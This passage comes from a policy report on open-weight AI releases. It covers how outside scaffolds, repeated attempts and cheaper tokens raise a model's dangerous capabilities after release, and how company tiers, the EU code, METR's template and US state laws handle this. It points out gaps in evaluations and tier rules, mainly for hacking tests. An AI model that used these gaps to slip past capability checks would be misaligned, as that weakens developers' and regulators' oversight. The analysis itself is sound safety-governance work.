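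DeepSeek's tiers prevent part of this. The first model to pass the strongest open one falls into L2 and needs a red-line analysis, which checks absolute risk. But every later model that scores just below it falls into L1, the least demanding tier, and as reported needs only routine evaluation. A careless release by any company would therefore raise the ceiling for L1. If the strongest open-weight model has already crossed a red line, perhaps because of a scaffold that appeared after its release, a model in L1 may have crossed it too.

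The argument from marginal risk works well for a single decision when other developers' releases are already fixed, but it is a poor basis for a rule that many developers follow at once, because each then treats the others' models as a given. Applying the red-line check to L1 models as well would close most of the gap with little extra work, since DeepSeek runs tests in all four areas anyway. The company's record of cumulative contribution could serve the same purpose if DeepSeek blocked a release when the total was high enough, but 程 reports no such limit.

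### Hosted access before the weights

Staged release could let a developer observe some of the headroom while it can still decide against publishing the weights. In 2019, the term described how OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 over nine months, publishing smaller versions before the full one. It now usually means offering hosted access first and publishing the weights later, if at all.

Z.AI delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, who include Z.AI staff, the company cited the model's potential for misuse and first let vetted security partners evaluate it in controlled settings. It then widened access, including through its API, and published the full weights once it had finished its safety evaluations and preparations. Tse and colleagues don't say how long each stage lasted or what result would have kept the weights private. Their account shows that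 a developer can delay a major open-weight release, but not what Z.AI learned from the delay.

Thinking Machines describes a longer series of possible stages. Defenders get early access to find and repair flaws, much as selected organizations did with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Vetted defenders can then fine-tune the model on the company's servers, and vetted researchers can examine its internals. The public gets monitored access before the weights are released, so the company can watch for patterns of misuse. The company can revoke access at any of these stages, and it does not promise to release the weights.

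Past gains give some idea of how much a hosted stage could reveal. Three of the six gains compared earlier came within about two months of release, so a three-month hosted stage would have been long enough for outsiders to find them. The stage would have ended before the gain on the university mathematics contest and well before gpt-oss-120b found the FreeBSD flaw.

The number of people with access matters as much as the time. Suppose one team in fifty would find a scaffold good enough to change the release decision. Ten vetted partners would have an 18% chance of including such a team, while 200 outside teams would have a 98% chance. Partners may be more motivated and skilled than average, but a release stage limited to a few of them is still a narrow search.

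Opening the hosted stage to the public creates a different problem, because the limits that make hosted access safe also lower the measured capability. Filters block dangerous requests, and rate limits discourage thousands of attempts. A serious attacker also has good reason to keep an effective method secret until the weights are available. A developer that sees no alarming use during this stage has therefore learned mostly how people behave when they know they are being monitored.

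A useful hosted stage would therefore give the public ordinary monitored access and give a larger set of vetted teams the model without filters. Those teams would have generous token budgets and perhaps a prize for the highest score on a fixed set of dangerous-capability tests. The developer would give its forecast to the teams' reviewers beforehand and withhold the weights if the best result exceeded the upper end of the forecast. The results would also provide the back-tests that forecasting methods lack. The stage would not reveal gains that depend on cheaper tokens or on stronger helper models that do not exist yet.

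Delay also has drawbacks, because researchers who need the weights have to wait, and defenders lose time if the stages take too long while comparable models spread. Thinking Machines wants the stages to move fast enough for the lessons to stay relevant. But the company also points out that a model it holds back today may become less risky as defenses improve.

DeepSeek's tiers would also reward waiting, but for a less reassuring reason. Suppose DeepSeek keeps a model that is in L2 for hacking on its own servers for four months. If a rival then publishes the weights of a stronger model, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs a red-line analysis. Yet the same weights may be more capable than before because of the scaffolds that outsiders built in the meantime.

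## What laws and official codes require

A company can change its own release policy at any time, so it matters whether any outside rule requires it to account for capability gains after release. The most relevant rule is the European Union's AI Act, which places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a class meant for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet those duties. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still show that it complies with the Act.

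### Elicitation and the safety margin in the European code

The code's Safety and Security chapter covers headroom in two places. One is an appendix on testing, available in an online edition of the code, Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The appendix requires developers to use state-of-the-art elicitation, for example by varying scaffolds, tools, prompts and the computation used per task. Their elicitation must at least match both the abilities of the misusers in their own risk scenarios and the scaffolds and tools that people are likely to use with the model. The appendix also requires enough computing budget for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

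A developer that gave its model one attempt per hacking task in a basic scaffold would have trouble defending that as state of the art. But the appendix sets no token budget or number of attempts, and it leaves the developer to describe the misuser. The code is more specific about people who might steal the weights, such as a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A misuser with that much money could buy roughly 100,000 long hacking runs at the $10 average AISI paid, while one with $1,000 could buy 100.

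Developers' published tests give some idea of how they interpret the duty. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the appendix with the practices of eight developers. It records flexible token limits in hacking tests and pass@5 results in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Five attempts may be realistic when each takes weeks in a laboratory, but they are far too few for a hacking task that an attacker can reset.

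The European Commission's text also requires developers to apply an "appropriate" safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin must account for "capability improvements after the time of assessment", under-elicitation, the past accuracy of similar assessments and the possible failure of safeguards. It is similar to the margin for headroom and measurement error in the release inequality. The text gives no size, formula or period for the margin.

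Developers have to explain the margin in a report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's reasoning would no longer hold. For an open-weight model, these could include a public scaffold that adds more than ten points to the model's hacking score, or a threefold fall in token prices. If a listed condition is met, the developer must update the report.

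According to the Future of Life Institute edition, other grounds for an update include additional tools, more inference compute and changes in how people use the model. An outsider's scaffold could therefore trigger a new assessment, although the code doesn't explicitly mention improvements made by outsiders. The public may never learn the size of the margin, because developers are only required to publish a summary of the report, and only where that helps assess or reduce the risk.

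### How the code treats open weights

The chapter has no general exemption for open-weight models with systemic risk. Developers must choose safeguards that suit how they release a model and can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. One example the European Commission gives is keeping the weights private at first. The duty to protect the weights from theft ends when the developer publishes them, and it doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one already available for download.

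A developer can also do less testing if its model is no more dangerous than an approved reference model. The new model must score no higher on "light-weight benchmarks", apart from minor differences, and must not raise materially different risk scenarios. The code requires a wide margin for uncertainty, but quick benchmarks can miss a difference that appears only with a large token budget, which is also a weakness of DeepSeek's tiers. If the reference model later loses its approved status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the full assessment, but outsiders may already have the weights by then.

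If a developer finds a model's risk unacceptable, its options under the code include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. These steps come too late once the weights are public, so the duties before release matter more for open-weight models. A developer must act before release if the risk is unacceptable or will foreseeably become so "soon", and must ensure that risks "are and will remain acceptable". The developer of a hosted model can keep risks acceptable by checking again every few months, but an open-weight developer can do so only by estimating, before release, what outsiders will be able to do with the weights.

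A developer could argue that "soon" limits the duty to a few months, and that nobody can foresee a scaffold that hasn't been invented. The code doesn't settle this. It does require developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They can give this estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution. The same format would suit a forecast for existing weights, but the code doesn't explicitly require such a forecast.

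*Overview of the Code of Practice* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the date from which the Commission can enforce the rules by demanding information, getting access to models and ordering recalls. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reports that this date applies to new models and that those already on the market in August 2025 have another year. On that timetable, in December 2026 the Commission can enforce the rules against a newly released open-weight model but not yet against the older ones.

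The Commission may still concentrate on a few companies. The experts who led the drafting wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 developers and warned that the training threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. They urged the Commission to focus on risks specific to the most advanced models. If it does, an open-weight model a few months behind the best closed ones could get little attention, even though outsiders will keep improving what it can do.

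### METR's sample procedure

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that a developer could adapt to meet the European code and California's law. METR does not claim that following the template would make the risks acceptable, or that METR would recommend the same steps if no law required them.

Under the template, developers testing agents try different scaffolds, such as tree search, and fine-tune the model to use tools. They then let each agent run until its performance starts to level off or the run costs as much as paying a skilled person to do the task. If an expert charges $100 an hour, the budget for a hacking task that would take the expert eight hours is $800. At AISI's price of $46 per 100 million tokens for GLM-5.2, that buys about 1.7 billion tokens, or 35 times AISI's larger limit for short hacking tasks.

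This is a much clearer rule than "adequate" compute, but it can still stop a test too early. Performance can level off with a poor scaffold when it would keep improving with a better one. An attacker may also pay more than the wage, since hiring a skilled criminal is difficult and risky. The rule also uses prices on the day of the test. If token prices halve within a year, the same $800 will buy about 3.5 billion tokens. A developer could allow for this by running some of the hardest tasks with as many tokens as it expects $800 to buy at the end of its forecast period.

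Whether a model crosses METR's example of a danger threshold for hacking also depends on the token budget. To cross it, a model must solve, half of the time, challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. AISI uses a stricter success rate of 80%. It estimates that the strongest models can solve challenges of about 14 hours at that rate with the larger budget, so they would clearly cross the threshold. With the smaller budget, the estimate is 2 hours, which doesn't show whether they could solve eight-hour challenges half of the time.

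The template also has developers tell evaluators whether someone with general experience, but no special knowledge of the model, could match their best result using a simple scaffold. If not, outsiders may still acquire the developer's know-how later, so the difference between the developer's result and that person's gives an estimate of headroom without a forecast.

METR mostly repeats the code's list of factors for the safety margin and gives no number. Its forecast form has blanks for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentile dates when a future model will reach a higher tier. A developer could add a second set of blanks for when outsiders with $100 per attempt will reach that tier using the current weights. For models in higher tiers, one suggested safeguard is API-only access, which rules out publishing the weights.

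### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines deployment as making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). This definition describes an open-weight release well. The law requires developers to publish information when they deploy a model, but it doesn't require them to test how far outsiders could improve the model.

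SB 53 requires companies with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and to summarize their risk assessments when they release a model. It sets no standard for elicitation and requires no safety margin. A company that includes a token budget in its framework must keep to it or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but the company can leave the budget out.

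The law also prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A company might have trouble relying on that exception if it said its model was incapable of a serious cyberattack when the model's performance in its own tests was still rising steeply at the largest budget tried.

Two exclusions in the definition of catastrophic risk matter for headroom. The first covers harm from a model combined with other software, but only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It would not apply if the model found a software flaw and the scaffold only organized the search. The second covers information that is already public from a source "other than a foundation model", so it does not apply merely because another open-weight model gives the same answer.

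California's SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which includes any fine-tuning by the developer but not the computation outsiders use for search. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token by the usual estimate, so a model such as Inkling, which uses 41 billion parameters for each token, would reach that threshold only after training on about 400 trillion tokens. It would reach the European threshold after about 41 trillion. An efficient open-weight model could therefore remain outside California's law no matter how much outsiders improve it.

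New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. An earlier version of the bill in the State Senate addressed headroom more directly than SB 53 does. It required developers to describe how their tests assessed whether a model could become more dangerous if someone modified it, ran it "with increased computational resources" or combined it with other software.

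Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended law, signed in March 2026, copies California's framework requirements. It drops the original law's annual outside audit and its ban on deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

| Later change | European code | SB 53, largely copied by New York | Earlier New York bill |
|---|---|---|---|
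| Outsiders modify the model | Safeguards must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning | Part of the definition of deployment | Tests had to cover it |
| Outsiders add software | Tests must match likely scaffolds and tools | Part of the definition of deployment | Tests had to cover it |
| Outsiders use more computation per task | A reason to update the risk report | Not mentioned | Tests had to cover it |

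New York could still restore some of this without a new law. Cooley notes that the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. The department could require developers to publish their token budgets, numbers of attempts and scaffolds, and to report whether scores were still rising when the tests ended.

Incident reports could also reveal capability gains after release, although an open-weight developer may know little about what happened. Under the governor's terms for signing the original act, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the developer could state in its report the limits of what it knew if an unaffiliated third party had modified the model.

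Congress may replace parts of both laws. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, July 2026), a bill, defines deployment in nearly the same words as California. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the bill would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting but leave general law in place. A U.S. Senate bill (2026) on testing before public release goes further by covering models that "could be modified to exhibit" high capability as well as those that already do.

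### SB 1047 and the limit on derivatives

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have made developers consider many of the changes that outsiders might make to a model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Under one draft, a developer could get an exemption only if the model would not come close to a hazardous capability, after allowing for a safety margin and "the possibility of posttraining modifications". According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, one version defined such modifications broadly, including fine-tuning, removing safeguards, giving the model tools or data, and combining it with other software.

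Under the final bill, an outsider who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer responsible for the result, which counted as a new model. Otherwise, the result remained a derivative of the original, and responsibility stayed with the original developer. The attacker OpenAI simulated for gpt-oss had a seven-figure budget, so such an attacker would not have become responsible for a covered model it altered.

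The bill's limit applied only to fine-tuning. A copy combined with other software still counted as a derivative, no matter how much computation the user spent running it. The original developer would therefore have had to consider harm from a scaffold whether it cost $100 or $100 million to run, although the bill's general standard of reasonable care would have limited what the developer had to do about the more expensive one. A rule for search would need its own limit, such as a maximum amount of spending per attack and a maximum number of years after release.

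### What government evaluators do with open models

Government institutes test open-weight models more thoroughly than the state laws require of developers. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how to test models at the upper limit of their abilities, including with better prompts and external tools. The institute discloses its token budgets, which go up to 100 million tokens per run, but it made no special effort to get the most out of the two open models it compared in July 2026.

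CAISI, its US counterpart, used only one token budget for its capture-the-flag tests of GLM-5.2. If both institutes published each open model's scores at two or more budgets and counted tokens the same way, developers and outside researchers could estimate how much a larger budget would raise the scores.

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 shortly before its planned release shows that governments can test a model early enough to inform the decision to release it. But the British institute has no regulation to enforce, as the European code's drafters point out, so a poor result would not by itself stop a release.

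Chinese standards have focused on whether hosted services refuse questions they should not answer. In 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published basic security requirements for generative AI services, which require a service to refuse at least 95% of a test bank of such questions. The test sets no token budget and doesn't cover what someone could do with downloaded weights and a scaffold. The red lines that DeepSeek adopted come closer to a test of dangerous capability, but they are not a national standard.

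### Liability for foreseeable gains

Victims of an attack might sue the developer even where no AI law sets a standard for elicitation. New York's act leaves existing legal remedies in place, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026). A negligence claim would depend partly on whether a reasonable developer would have foreseen the harm and taken precautions.

A developer could be liable if it didn't run a test that would have revealed the capability an attacker later used, because a court might find that skipping the test was careless. Developers know that outsiders will build scaffolds and make repeated attempts, because researchers publish results from both and SB 53's definition of deployment includes combining a model with other software. They can also measure part of the gain from these methods for a few hundred dollars at AISI's prices.

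Older New York cases about machinery suggest how a court might treat modifications. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), the state's highest court held that a manufacturer was not liable for a design defect when a customer had cut away a safety gate, even if the manufacturer could have foreseen the change. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), which involved a meat grinder with its guard removed, the same court held that a manufacturer could still be liable for failing to warn about such a change.

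Removing a model's refusals resembles removing a machine's safety guard, but adding a scaffold leaves the weights as the developer published them. A victim could therefore argue that the attacker used the product as supplied. It is unsettled whether courts would treat published weights as a product. The developer could argue that the attacker's deliberate crime, rather than the release, caused the harm.

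Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and the developer's actions were a "substantial factor" in it. The amended act dropped both causation tests. This broadens the risks a developer must address under the act, but it doesn't determine who would win a private lawsuit.

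Open-weight developers reasonably object to broad liability because they have no control over how their models are later used. If they had to pay for every misuse, small companies and universities might stop publishing weights, even for models whose benefits far outweigh their risks. Liability could also discourage forecasting, because a written estimate that outsiders would raise a model's capabilities to a dangerous level is strong evidence that the developer foresaw the danger.

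A narrower rule could answer much of this objection by basing liability on the tests a careful developer would have run. Suppose a public scaffold available on release day could raise a model's capabilities past a danger threshold for $1,000. A developer that never tried it would be liable for resulting harm, while one that tested properly and published its results would have a defense. The developer would not be liable if the same attack became possible only three years later, with the help of a much stronger model that nobody had foreseen.
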